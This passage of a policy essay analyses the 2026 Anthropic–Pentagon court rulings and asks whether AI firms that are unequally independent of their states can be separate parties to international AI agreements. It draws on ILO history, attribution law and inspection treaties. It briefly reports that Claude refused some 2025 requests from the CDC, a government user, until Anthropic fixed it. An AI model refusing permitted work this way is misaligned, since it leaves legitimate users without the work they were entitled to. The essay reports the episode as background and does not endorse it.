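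Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, defined the words much more broadly. He took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis from a technology industry group that had supported Anthropic in court. Neither definition requires a bad motive, and Katsas's test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

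Anthropic controls how Claude behaves by training it to follow a written set of principles and to refuse some tasks. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Katsas noted that these restrictions had stopped Claude from doing work for government users more than once. In one such case, described in the San Francisco record, Claude refused some requests in 2025 from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

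The statute's text gives the majority some support. In 2018 Congress wrote "any person" where the older statute has "an adversary", and it applied "maliciously" to only one of the verbs. But the majority's definitions are broad. Every software company controls the design of what it sells, and most licences don't allow some uses. Even the control OpenAI says it keeps over its safeguards might fall under these definitions.

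Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point. She concluded that Anthropic did not fit the Act's definition, because Congress had aimed that definition at "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a supply chain risk if it is willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

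Party loyalty does not fully explain the split. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and Joe Biden appointed Lin, but another Republican, George H. W. Bush, appointed Henderson.

The disagreement matters for any promise of restraint a firm makes to foreign rivals. If a firm promised to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and openly trained them to refuse such work, the 2018 Act would not apply to it on Henderson's reading, but the majority's reading could make the firm a supply chain risk because of the same training that made its promise credible.

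The majority also rejected Anthropic's due process claim. The Act normally requires an agency to warn a supplier before excluding it, but the agency can delay the notice if national security is urgently at stake. Katsas held that the Pentagon had told Anthropic about the exclusion promptly and given it a fair opportunity to contest the decision afterwards. It is hard to see what the emergency was, since the Pentagon had used Claude under the same limits for about a year and planned to keep using it for up to six more months.

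### Did the Pentagon punish the refusal or the criticism?

The rulings on the two statutes are compatible because the statutes are worded differently. The rulings on free speech are harder to reconcile. Katsas saw "no causal connection" between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion, in a passage that Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes at length. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and in January 2026 Amodei had published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons. The Pentagon kept negotiating throughout and acted only when Anthropic turned down a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential.

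Lin noted that, in the same weeks, the threats began after the press reported the dispute, and the ban came the day after Amodei's public statement. The timing cannot show whether the government reacted to the refusal or the criticism, because Amodei's statement contained both. Michael's memo is better evidence, and it partly supports both judges. It says the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its own terms, and rose further when the company took its case to the press.

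Katsas is probably right that the Pentagon would have left Anthropic alone if it had signed, since Michael was still trying to get Amodei to sign after the designation. This weakens the government lawyers' argument to Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said, a risk that signing could not have removed. Lin better explains why the response was so harsh. An agency that merely wanted a new supplier would have had no reason to denounce the old one on social media, or to ban it from unrelated business, before completing a risk assessment.

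Katsas's account should worry a firm considering whether to refuse its government more than Lin's. If Lin is right, the firm might avoid the worst consequences by keeping quiet, and it can sue if it is punished for speaking out. But if Katsas is right, even a polite, private refusal is enough to get the firm excluded, and the First Amendment would not protect it.

### The government's case

A commander who plans an operation around an AI model has to know beforehand that it will do the job. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 it would have to call them "in real time" if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but an officer under attack would have to wait for the company's permission.

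The Pentagon had another reason to worry after an Anthropic executive, talking to a military software contractor during an overseas operation, questioned the use of Claude. It is unclear from the record whether the executive was concerned about the ethics, the law or Claude's ability to do the task. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection, and there is no sign that the company tried to interfere. Even so, the D.C. Circuit thought the episode had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed, and a military could reasonably want to avoid that doubt.

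There is also a democratic argument. Congress and elected officials decide what the armed forces may lawfully do, and voters can replace them but not Amodei. This argument applies more strongly to surveillance than to weapons, because Anthropic is describing the limits of its own product when it says that Claude is too unreliable to choose targets, whereas saying that surveillance law is out of date means asking the government to accept a company's view of what the law ought to forbid.

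Those are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy its AI elsewhere. They also partly justify keeping Claude out of the systems that contractors build for the military, because targeting software that runs on Claude would have the same weaknesses whoever sold it. They do not explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude, or why a contractor could not use it for work unrelated to the military. The D.C. Circuit upheld the narrower exclusion, which covers the Pentagon's contracts and their subcontracts, and Lin struck down the rest.

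### Where the cases stand

Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026), lawyers at Jones Walker, explain that Lin entered final judgment and vacated the section 3252 designation. The exclusion under the 2018 Act remains in force. Civilian agencies can use Claude again, and defence contractors can use it for other customers, but the Pentagon will not buy it or let contractors use it in work for the military.

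On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary of war "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of a bad motive. It also complains that Hegseth gave only one sentence to justify skipping the usual warning, and that an American company now gets less protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations.

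The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, though Henderson's dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling give the court further reasons to rehear the case.

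The government appealed Lin's preliminary order in April, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. The government also had 60 days, until late October, to appeal her final judgment, but it is unclear whether it did.

### How independent was Anthropic?

The government had no known shares in Anthropic, so it could not use ownership to make the company comply. Private investors were anxious enough to ask questions, but they could not easily have replaced Amodei with someone who would sign, because the trust had power over the board. The pressure came through customers instead, which no one could have foreseen from a list of shareholders.

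The case is weaker evidence of what the government can legally compel, because in February Anthropic was turning down a contract term, not defying an order. When the Commerce Department sent an order by letter in June, Anthropic obeyed the same evening. Together, the two episodes suggest that a large American developer can refuse terms the government seeks as a customer but will obey the orders it gives as a regulator, at least until a court steps in.

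Anthropic survived its refusal. It kept both limits, released new models and by September was aiming for a valuation in the trillions. But it had advantages that other firms might lack. Most of its business was with private customers, officials wanted its next model, and it obtained a court order 17 days after suing. A small company that sold mainly to defence contractors might have failed in those 17 days, or given in before the deadline.

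Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment "without any prior 'findings or process'", and after the D.C. Circuit's ruling lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Contractors that follow this advice will go further than the exclusion requires, so Anthropic could lose business that the government has no power to prohibit.

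The firm did very well on disclosure. Before the deadline, Amodei told the public what the Pentagon wanted and why Anthropic would not agree. The lawsuits then revealed Michael's memo and months of private emails. If Anthropic had promised foreign developers to keep its models out of autonomous weapons, they could have followed the dispute almost day by day. But they could not have checked how the military was using the copies of Claude it already had, because Anthropic could not see that either. Future disputes may be harder to follow. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests contractors may now be more careful about publicising disagreements with the Pentagon.

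Anthropic had plenty of other customers in the United States, so it never had to threaten to leave the country. Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" would have cut it off from many of those customers and from the suppliers of its computing power. The ban was the most dangerous of the measures, and Lin's order stopped it.

The refusal did much less to restrain the military, which had a replacement from OpenAI within hours of the ban. Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in a message to staff that later leaked. Some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in court in their personal capacities, but OpenAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, and Google reportedly followed. If all the leading developers had insisted on the same two limits, Hegseth could not have told Amodei that he had other vendors.

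## Can firms be separate parties if one side's firms are arms of their state?

Suppose an AI agreement counted firms from both countries as separate parties, each with a vote alongside the governments. If the Chinese firms always followed Beijing, Beijing would in effect have several votes, while Washington could rely only on its own, because American firms might break with it, as Anthropic did.

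### Beijing's extra votes

Firms that always vote with their state could give it a veto that the other state lacks. In a hypothetical council, two states and three firms from each have one vote apiece, and a measure needs six of the eight votes to pass, so any three members can block it. If the Chinese firms always vote with Beijing, their bloc of four can block any measure. Washington can block a measure that the bloc supports only if at least two American firms vote with Washington.

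Suppose Beijing backs a measure that Washington opposes. The measure starts with four votes and needs two more from the three American firms. If each firm decides by tossing a coin, at least two vote yes in four of the eight equally likely outcomes, so the measure passes half the time. A measure that Washington backs and Beijing opposes cannot pass, because it can get at most four votes.

The chance that a measure passes depends on how many of the firms follow their governments:

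| How the firms vote | Beijing for, Washington against | Washington for, Beijing against | Both governments for |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six toss coins | 11% | 11% | 34% |
| Chinese firms follow Beijing, American firms toss coins | 50% | 0% | 88% |
| All six follow their own governments | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The council is unfair only when one government controls its firms and the other doesn't. When both governments want a measure, independent firms mostly obstruct it, which would be useful if the measure were reckless but harmful if it were an agreement to slow down.

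### The Soviet employers

The International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919 to set labour standards, faced a similar problem. Each member country sends four delegates, two for its government, one for its employers and one for its workers, and each delegate votes separately. The founders assumed that employers and workers would be independent of their governments. But in October 1936 the Soviet Union sent Alfred Kaulin, an official in the government department for water transport, as its employers' delegate.

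Windmuller's *Soviet Employers in the ILO* reconstructs the dispute that followed. The shipowners' delegates protested that such appointments would "give an undue preponderance of votes to certain Governments". The ILO's secretariat disagreed, arguing that an employer is whoever performs an employer's function, which a state can do as well as a private owner. Its one condition was that outsiders could distinguish the state bodies running industry from the government itself.

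The employers wanted the Permanent Court of International Justice to settle the matter. In January 1938 a committee voted 8 to 7 against asking the court, and the ILO's governing body agreed, 20 to 8. Windmuller thinks the governments acted for political reasons. Nazi Germany was threatening its neighbours, several countries were leaving the ILO, and Western governments did not want to offend a possible ally.

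The employers had also weakened their own case by helping to seat delegates from Fascist Italy's state-controlled unions at every conference since 1923, over the workers' objections. An American government that objected to Chinese firms while directing its own would weaken its case in a similar way.

The Soviet Union stopped attending the ILO in 1937, and its return in 1954 revived the dispute. Its employer delegates were now mostly factory directors, according to the notes to Harold Jacobson's *The USSR and ILO* (1960). That June, the ILO's conference gave employer delegates from seven Communist countries seats on its committees as deputy members. The chief American employers' delegate threatened to recommend that the United States never send another employer delegation, according to *Communists in I.L.O*, a newspaper report from Geneva.

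The United States gave notice in November 1975 that it would leave the ILO. A letter from the White House (1976) listed "the erosion of the tripartite principle" among the reasons. The labor secretary, John Dunlop, had complained in a paper that totalitarian states "persistently seek to weaken the role of Workers and Employers". Seidman (1975) forwarded the paper in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for Economic Affairs (Seidman) to President Ford*.

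The same paper shows how much trouble independent delegates can cause their own government. American union delegates walked out of the 1975 conference after it gave observer status to the Palestine Liberation Organization. Their federation, the AFL-CIO, then refused to support paying American dues to the ILO and pressed Congress to cut them off. Dunlop advised that the government could not take part effectively without its unions and employers. The United States left in 1977 and came back in 1980. With enough support in Congress, American AI firms might likewise go beyond voting against Washington and push it out of an agreement.

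The ILO survived all this partly because a labour convention applies only in countries that ratify it, so a bloc of Communist delegates gained little beyond publicity. The Spectator's *Moscow Hand-outs* complained that the three-part delegations gave Soviet satellites a "triple opportunity" to voice Moscow's views, but this posed little danger. Extra votes would be worth much more on a small council that could order its members to stop training a model.

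### Do Chinese firms vote together?

Companies vote directly in some of the bodies that set technical standards. ITIF (2021), an American technology policy think tank, describes an accusation that Chinese representatives there vote as a bloc for the outcome their government prefers.

The best-known case doesn't fit the accusation that Chinese firms are arms of their state very well. In 2016 the industry body 3GPP was choosing how 5G equipment would encode data. Huawei promoted a method called Polar, and the American company Qualcomm led support for another, LDPC. For the channel that carries users' data, only Huawei voted for Polar alone, according to TechNode (2018). Most Chinese manufacturers wanted a combination of the two, and the Chinese computer maker Lenovo voted for LDPC, which won. That November Lenovo voted for Polar for a separate control channel, and Polar won.

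Few people outside the industry noticed until May 2018, just after the United States stopped American companies from selling chips to another Chinese telecoms firm. Sixth Tone's *China's Tech Luminaries Back Lenovo Amid Public Backlash* reports that most of the stories that then circulated accused Lenovo of betraying China's interests. Lenovo's co-founder, Liu Chuanzhi, replied that "Chinese companies should be united".

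Defense One (2021) quotes an American official who believed that the backlash had made Lenovo change its vote. The dates don't fit, because both votes took place in 2016. The votes also concerned different channels. China Policy's *global 5G standards* reports that Huang Ying, a Lenovo vice-president, said many other Chinese firms had supported LDPC and that the debates were about the interests of companies rather than countries.

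So Chinese companies divided over a technology that mattered a great deal to Huawei, the national champion in telecoms. In these accounts, the pressure on Lenovo came from the media and angry internet users, with no mention of an official order. But the next company to consider voting against Huawei will have remembered that pressure.

People who want firms to have separate seats can use this case to argue that control is a matter of degree and varies by subject. The events of 2026 partly support them. Beijing kept close control of foreign takeovers, American investment and researchers' travel, but there is no public sign that it decided how developers tested their models. Chinese firms might well disagree with one another, and with Beijing, about which safety test to adopt.

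But partial independence weakens a bloc less than one might expect. Suppose each of the three Chinese firms on the invented council follows Beijing 90% of the time, independently of the others. Beijing needs only two of them to block a measure that everyone else supports, so it could block such measures 97% of the time. Even if each firm followed Beijing only 70% of the time, Beijing could block 78% of them. The firms would probably follow Beijing most reliably on the matters it cared about most, which would surely include a limit on frontier models.

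### Exposing a breach and stopping one

An agreement may consist only of promises by each party, with no voting. In that case, an independent firm is valuable mainly because it might refuse if its government secretly told it to cheat.

Suppose three firms have promised not to train models above a certain size, and their government secretly orders all three to break the promise. Each firm has a 30% chance of refusing, independently of the others. At least one firm refuses 66% of the time, because the chance that all three comply is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. But if the government needs only one willing firm, it can break the agreement 97% of the time, because the chance that all three refuse is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%.

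Independent firms may therefore expose breaches far more often than they stop them. Similarly, when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the refusal became known worldwide, but the military turned to OpenAI. A firm's refusal does stop a breach if the government needs every firm, for example because each holds part of the necessary computing power.

The 66% estimate is optimistic because it depends on every firm that refuses also telling the other parties. If only half of such firms did, the chance of exposure would fall to 39%. A careful government would also approach one firm at a time and stop as soon as one agreed. There would then be a refusal only if the first firm refused. The chance of that is 30%, or lower if officials knew which firm was most likely to agree and approached it first.

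The firms' decisions may not be independent of one another either. If the same threat worked on all three, they would tend to comply together or refuse together. If they always made the same choice, the chance that at least one refuses and the chance that all refuse would both be 30%.

If Chinese firms never refused a secret order, they would never expose their government, and the other parties would have to rely on inspectors, defectors or spies. American firms would be more likely to expose theirs. The American government might resent that risk, but it would give Beijing more reason to believe American promises.

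### When does a company's act count as the state's?

International courts have had to separate companies from states for a long time, and the rules they use are called the law of attribution. The UN's International Law Commission set out the main ones in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts accept much of what they contain as customary law. Three of them matter most for companies:

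- Article 4 covers organs of the state, such as ministries, courts and city governments. A state can't avoid responsibility for a body that really acts as its organ by calling it something else.
- Article 5 covers bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority. A railway company with police powers acts for the state when it arrests someone, but not when it sells a ticket.
- Article 8 covers people or companies that are in fact acting on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control, when they do the thing in question.

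Under any of these articles, state ownership alone does not make a state responsible for a firm's conduct. In one case, Iran's state oil company had taken an American company's property. The tribunal did not hold Iran responsible because there was no proof that the government had used its ownership to direct the seizure.

Article 8 is the closest of the three to the idea of an arm of the state, since both depend on who decided the particular conduct. The ICJ, the UN court that hears disputes between states, applies it strictly. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), it found that the United States had financed and supported the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. But it held that heavy subsidies, and even general control over a dependent force, did not make the United States responsible for the contras' abuses. For that, the United States would have needed "effective control"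 of the operations in which the abuses took place.

In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), the court applied the same test to the 1995 Srebrenica massacre, in which Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 men. The government in Belgrade had given those forces money and weapons and paid some of their officers. The court found no proof that Belgrade had ordered the massacre or had effective control of it. It also found that the forces had some real autonomy, so they were not in the "complete dependence" on Belgrade that would have led the court to treat them as a state organ.

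A government could therefore subsidise a developer, put a director on its board and decide when its researchers may travel, and still not be responsible for what the developer did. Someone would have to show that the government had directed the act itself. For exceptionally grave charges, the ICJ requires "fully conclusive" evidence, including evidence that the act is attributable to the state. A less serious charge might need less proof, but a secret order leaves very little evidence.

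#### Trade and investment cases

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has had a similar argument over subsidies. Its rules cover financial help from a government or "any public body", and the United States argued that a company was a public body if a state owned most of its shares. A WTO panel agreed, but the Appellate Body reversed it in 2011 in the DS379 case. *The Appellate Body Report in DS379 (US-AD/CVD)* (2011), a post on a trade law blog, explains that a company is a public body only if the state has given it authority to perform a government function. The Appellate Body still accepted that China's state-owned commercial banks were public bodies, because there was evidence that their lending carried out government policy.

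American officials never accepted the ruling. In criticism reproduced by WITA, an American trade association, they say it misses a "potentially vast number" of companies that governments own or control. Judges also disagreed about it in a later case between the same two countries, and one of the three hearing the appeal wrote a separate opinion, Third World Network reported.

The ruling may have been less of an obstacle than American officials feared. *Chinese State-Owned Enterprises and WTO's Anti-Subsidy Regime* (Chiang, 2018) examined 45 American duty orders against Chinese goods and concluded that investigators could still show that state-owned companies were public bodies. One reason is that investigators may decide on the "facts available" when a government or company withholds information. Secrecy can therefore count against a state in a subsidy investigation, whereas it protects a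 state at the ICJ, where the accuser has to prove the case. The subsidy approach would suit AI better, since the other parties will rarely see the order that caused a breach.

In investment arbitration, a state-owned company usually wants to be treated as separate from its state. ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, hears claims by foreign investors against governments but not claims by one government against another. In 1972 its first secretary-general, Aron Broches, proposed that a state-owned company should count as an investor unless it was acting as the government's agent or performing an essentially governmental function.

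Yemen relied on this test when Beijing Urban Construction, a wholly state-owned Chinese company, brought a claim over a $115 million contract for an airport terminal in Sana'a. It alleged that Yemeni forces had assaulted and detained its staff and kept it off the site. Yemen replied that the claimant was really China. It pointed to the company's Communist Party committee, which had to monitor how the company carried out national policies, and argued that "the Chinese State is the ultimate decision maker".

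The tribunal rejected this objection in ICSID's *Decision on Jurisdiction* (2017). It found such controls unsurprising in a Chinese state-owned company and mostly irrelevant. The company had won the contract in open competition and worked as an ordinary builder, so it was not China's agent on this project. The tribunal called the Broches test the "mirror image" of Articles 5 and 8.

It also agreed with an earlier case, *CSOB v. Slovakia* (1999), which focused on the nature of a firm's activities rather than their purpose. CSOB was a bank that had spent much of its existence carrying out the foreign transactions its government wanted. The tribunal let it sue anyway, because banking is commercial by nature. Critics objected that the tribunal had all but described CSOB as a state agent and then admitted it as an investor.

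That reasoning would be a poor guide for an AI agreement. Training a large model is a commercial activity by nature, and it looks much the same whether the developer wants a better chatbot or the government wants a better weapon. Foreign parties would care about the purpose of the training and who had asked for it.

### DeepSeek and Anthropic

If DeepSeek promised foreign developers that it would pause a training run and then continued it, China would not be responsible under Article 4 on the public evidence. DeepSeek is a private company with too much money and too many aims of its own to count as completely dependent on the state. Article 5 would not apply either, because no known law gives DeepSeek governmental powers.

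That leaves Article 8. The travel restrictions and the reported registration for export licences show that Beijing has a great deal of power over DeepSeek, but Washington also had a great deal of power over the contras, and that was not enough. The other parties would need evidence that officials had told DeepSeek to continue this particular run. Anyone at the company who provided that evidence would run a serious risk under Chinese secrecy law.

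Anthropic, like DeepSeek, is not an organ of its home state. Selling software to an army does not give the seller governmental powers, so Article 5 wouldn't apply to Anthropic's military work. The company was plainly acting for itself when it refused the Pentagon's terms, but in June it cut off foreigners' access to two models on the Commerce Department's orders.

If the United States had promised other countries access to those models, it would have been responsible for breaking the promise, because the Commerce Department's letter was an act of the government. This is true even if a company obeying a regulation is not acting for the regulator.

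On the public record, the American government has more clearly directed Anthropic than the Chinese government has directed DeepSeek. The difference probably has more to do with what outsiders can see than with which government has more control. Anthropic could publish the American government's order the day it arrived. In the nearest Chinese equivalent, the ban on Meta's purchase of Manus, Beijing made the announcement itself.

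A state can also be responsible for informal instructions to firms, if there is proof of them. In 1988 a trade panel treated the Japanese government's guidance to chipmakers on export prices as a government measure, although it was not legally binding. If China had promised other countries not to do so, it would be responsible for telling Moonshot to turn down American investors. The same would apply to the United States for asking OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers.

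The law of attribution was designed to decide who is responsible for something that has already happened. A state deciding whether to let a firm join an agreement needs to know what the firm would do under pressure later. A firm that has never received an improper order counts as separate from its state under all three articles, even if it would obey the first one it received. The tests based on compulsion, refusal and disclosure are better suited to that decision.

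### American firms can be commandeered too

Defenders of Chinese firms can fairly reply that Washington also directs American developers when it considers an issue important enough, as it did over the release of new models in 2026. Chinese experts quoted in the Global Times already see the companies and the White House as pursuing the same policy, so Beijing might count all four American votes as Washington's.

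In the invented council, if each American firm sided with Washington four times out of five, a Chinese measure that Washington opposed would pass only 10% of the time, instead of 50%. It would never pass if the American firms always sided with Washington. The charge that Beijing alone gets extra votes therefore depends heavily on American firms being willing to vote against Washington.

It is hard to judge how willing American firms are to oppose their government. Their leaders' September call for a slowdown shows that they will disagree with Washington in public, but it doesn't show that they would vote together for a binding limit if the president threatened them over it.

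The reply therefore makes the arrangement look fairer but doesn't justify separate seats. If both governments can direct their firms on the decisions that matter, the council in effect has two members, and its other six seats are redundant. The American firms would still be more useful witnesses than the Chinese ones. They can sue, and they can often publish what the government has asked of them, so other parties would have a better chance of finding out that Washington had taken control of the firms.

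### Is a controlled firm easier to bind?

State control of firms may make international agreements easier. If Beijing decides what DeepSeek does, a promise from Beijing also covers DeepSeek, so foreign governments don't have to persuade each Chinese developer separately or worry that one will secretly race ahead against Beijing's wishes. Similarly, in the invented council, measures that both governments wanted passed most easily when all the firms obeyed their governments.

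Washington might find it harder than Beijing to carry out its side of an agreement to pause. None of the powers it used in 2026 clearly lets it halt a training run inside the United States. It would probably need a new law, which a developer could challenge in court. An American pause might therefore start later and be less certain than a Chinese one, even if both governments were equally sincere.

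International law supports the argument, within limits. A state is responsible for its own organs even when officials exceed their powers or ignore instructions. It can also have a duty to prevent harm by people it doesn't fully control. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the International Court of Justice found that Serbia was not responsible for the Srebrenica massacre itself but had broken its duty under the Genocide Convention to try to prevent it. Serbia had more influence over the Bosnian Serb forces than any other government but had not used that influence.

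An AI treaty with a similar duty would make each government answer for its developers whether or not they were arms of the state, and would require more of the government with more influence over its firms. But Belgrade's duty was only to use all reasonable means to prevent the massacre, not to succeed. Bosnia also received no compensation for Belgrade's failure to act, because the court could not be sure that acting would have prevented the massacre. A country that lost its lead in AI because a rival's firm cheated would probably want more than a declaration that the rival's government should have done more to prevent it.

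Beijing also has less control over its companies than the argument assumes. A developer that expected to profit from a forbidden training run might delay complying with a pause, as most of the state-owned companies that Beijing ordered out of the property business did with that order. Beijing could probably enforce a pause on a few developers more easily than it enforced that order on dozens of companies, but it would have to keep monitoring them.

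The more serious weakness is that control helps only while the government wants to comply. A controlled firm is less likely to cheat on its own, but more likely to help its government cheat and keep quiet about it. On the earlier figures, a government that ordered three fairly independent firms to break a promise would face at least one refusal 66% of the time, while one with three obedient firms would face none. Which risk is worse depends on who has more reason to cheat. That may be the firms if the limit is on commercial products, but it is probably the governments if the limit is on models with military uses. In the military case, the obedience of Chinese firms would make Beijing's promise harder to trust.

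Companies tend to describe their ties to the state in whatever way suits their case. Beijing Urban Construction told its tribunal that it was an ordinary business, and won. Pangang, a group of Chinese state-owned companies facing criminal charges in the United States, argued that it was immune because the Chinese government ultimately owned and controlled it. An appeals court rejected its claim under the main immunity statute because the companies had not made even the preliminary showing that the statute covered them (*United States v. Pangang Group Company, Ltd*). The two cases arose under different laws, and each company may have believed what it said.

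A government negotiating over AI could not reasonably claim, about the same promise, both that it controls a firm and that the firm decides for itself. If Beijing guarantees that DeepSeek will pause on the grounds that it can make DeepSeek do so, DeepSeek's own signature adds little, and giving DeepSeek a vote gives Beijing a second one. If Beijing says instead that DeepSeek decides for itself, the other parties need some evidence that DeepSeek could refuse an order to resume.

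## What kinds of agreement could work when firms are unequally independent?

An agreement on AI could work without giving companies a vote or even requiring them to sign. Governments could take responsibility for their firms' conduct, or let inspectors into data centres regardless of who owns them. Firms could also make their own commitments, or take part only by reporting what they know. All four designs have precedents, but they require different things from firms.

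| Design | Precedents | What a firm must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Governments answer for their firms | Outer Space Treaty; Chemical Weapons Convention | Obey its own government |
| Inspectors visit sites | Inspections of private chemical plants | Open its doors when its government tells it to |
| Firms sign promises | Seoul commitments; China AI Industry Alliance's commitments | Keep its word even if its government objects |
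| Firms act as witnesses | Air accident investigations; complaints to the ILO | Report what it knows, including about its government |

### Governments answer for their firms

In 1962 the Soviet Union, which had no private industry, proposed at the United Nations that only states should operate in space. The United States would not agree. That year NASA launched Telstar, a communications satellite owned by the telephone company AT&T. The two sides' compromise became Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Private companies may operate in space, but their governments must authorise and continually supervise them, and bear international responsibility for what they do.

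Under this rule, nobody had to settle how independent AT&T was. On the usual reading of Article VI, a country that complains about a company's conduct in space doesn't have to prove that a government directed the conduct, although the general law of attribution would require that proof. If an AI treaty copied the article, China would be responsible for a breach by DeepSeek and the United States for a breach by Anthropic, whether the company or the government had made the decision.

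Space law also makes a state pay for any damage on the ground caused by an object it launches, without proof of fault. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981. A similar rule could cover the damage from an AI model hacking into a foreign hospital. If a country lost its lead in AI because a rival cheated, that loss would be much harder to price.

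Companies can still evade their supervisors. In 2017 the American telecoms regulator refused to license four tiny satellites built by Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, because they might be too small to track. Swarm launched them anyway in January 2018, on an Indian rocket. The regulator fined it $900,000, but the satellites were already in orbit. An AI developer might similarly rent computing power in a country outside the treaty.

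The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, specifies more precisely how governments must control private actors. Each member must make the treaty's bans part of its criminal law, apply them to its citizens abroad and set up a national authority to deal with the inspectors. The United States was slow to comply. Congress passed the implementing law in 1998, regulators issued the detailed rules at the end of 1999, and inspections of American chemical companies began only in 2000, years after inspectors had started visiting plants elsewhere. An American pause on AI training might also start late while Congress passes a law and regulators write the rules.

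This design suffers little if one side's firms cannot refuse their government, because it relies on their obedience. The danger is that the government itself cheats. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectors, and then set up Biopreparat. This nominally civilian drug-making organisation employed tens of thousands of people and secretly developed germ weapons. Western governments learned much of what they know about it from Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of its institutes, who defected in 1989 during a business trip to France. China's limits on AI researchers' travel would make a similar defection harder.

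### Inspecting the site, whoever owns it

The Chemical Weapons Convention, unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, has inspectors, and most of the industrial plants they visit are commercial. Governments declare the plants that make or use certain chemicals above set quantities, and the inspectors choose which to visit. Phosgene, for example, was a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Inspectors may visit a plant that makes more than 200 tonnes of it a year, with five days' notice. They have up to 24 hours to check that the plant's activities match the government's declaration and that it isn't making nerve agents or other banned weapons.

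The treaty's rules are the same for a state-owned plant in China and a private one in Texas, but their owners have different rights at home. If an American company refuses to let the inspectors in, the US government has to get a warrant from a judge. This protects the company, but its refusal alone can't block an inspection.

A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The inspected country has no right to refuse, though it may cover sensitive equipment and log off computers. No country has asked for a challenge inspection in the treaty's nearly thirty years. Congress also authorized the president to refuse one that might threaten national security, though the treaty does not allow such refusals. The routine visits have therefore worked much better than challenge inspections, which were meant to catch determined cheats.

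#### What would inspectors do in a data centre?

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a small city, so a large site is hard to hide. Inspectors could count the chips and compare their serial numbers with sales records. But they would also need to know what the chips were doing, and a chip looks the same whether it is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. In chemical weapons inspections, by contrast, a sample can show that a plant has made nerve agent.

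In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a solution in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights it was working on, a short code from which nobody could reconstruct the weights. The developer would keep its training data and settings. Inspectors would later collect fingerprints from a sample of chips and ask the developer which training run had produced them. If the developer lied, rerunning short stretches of that run would produce fingerprints that didn't match. Inspectors would also have to trace chip ownership, so that nobody could build up a large stock in secret.

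The states-only draft treaty on superintelligence takes a similar approach. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in China's draft export controls, and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Rival governments have never run a system like this. Running one would also get harder as developers learn to train strong models with fewer chips, and as China makes more of its own chips, which leave no foreign sales records.

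It would matter less here that Chinese firms can't refuse their government's demands or disclose them, because inspectors would check chips and logs as well as listen to managers. In 1992 the UN's nuclear agency took samples in North Korea, where the government had complete control of the site, and found that the country had separated plutonium more than the one time it had admitted. But in the 1980s the same agency regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear site and missed secret work in other buildings there. Firms' independence would still matter, because a state that can silence everyone at a company can more easily hide a second data centre.

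State control also helps with inspections. DeepSeek might need Beijing's permission to show foreigners its training records, and Beijing could grant that permission as part of its own promise.

It is unclear whether either government would admit the other's inspectors. Some American officials wanted new models withheld even from British government testers, and they are unlikely to accept a team that includes Chinese inspectors. They might accept a system that gave inspectors fingerprints and meter readings but never the weights, though someone both sides trusted would still have to do the rerunning.

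### Promises that firms sign

The best-known promises by AI companies are in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Electronic Specifier's *Tech companies agree safety commitments on development of AI* lists the original 16 signatories. Nine were American, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The others came from Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China (Zhipu, now Z.ai).

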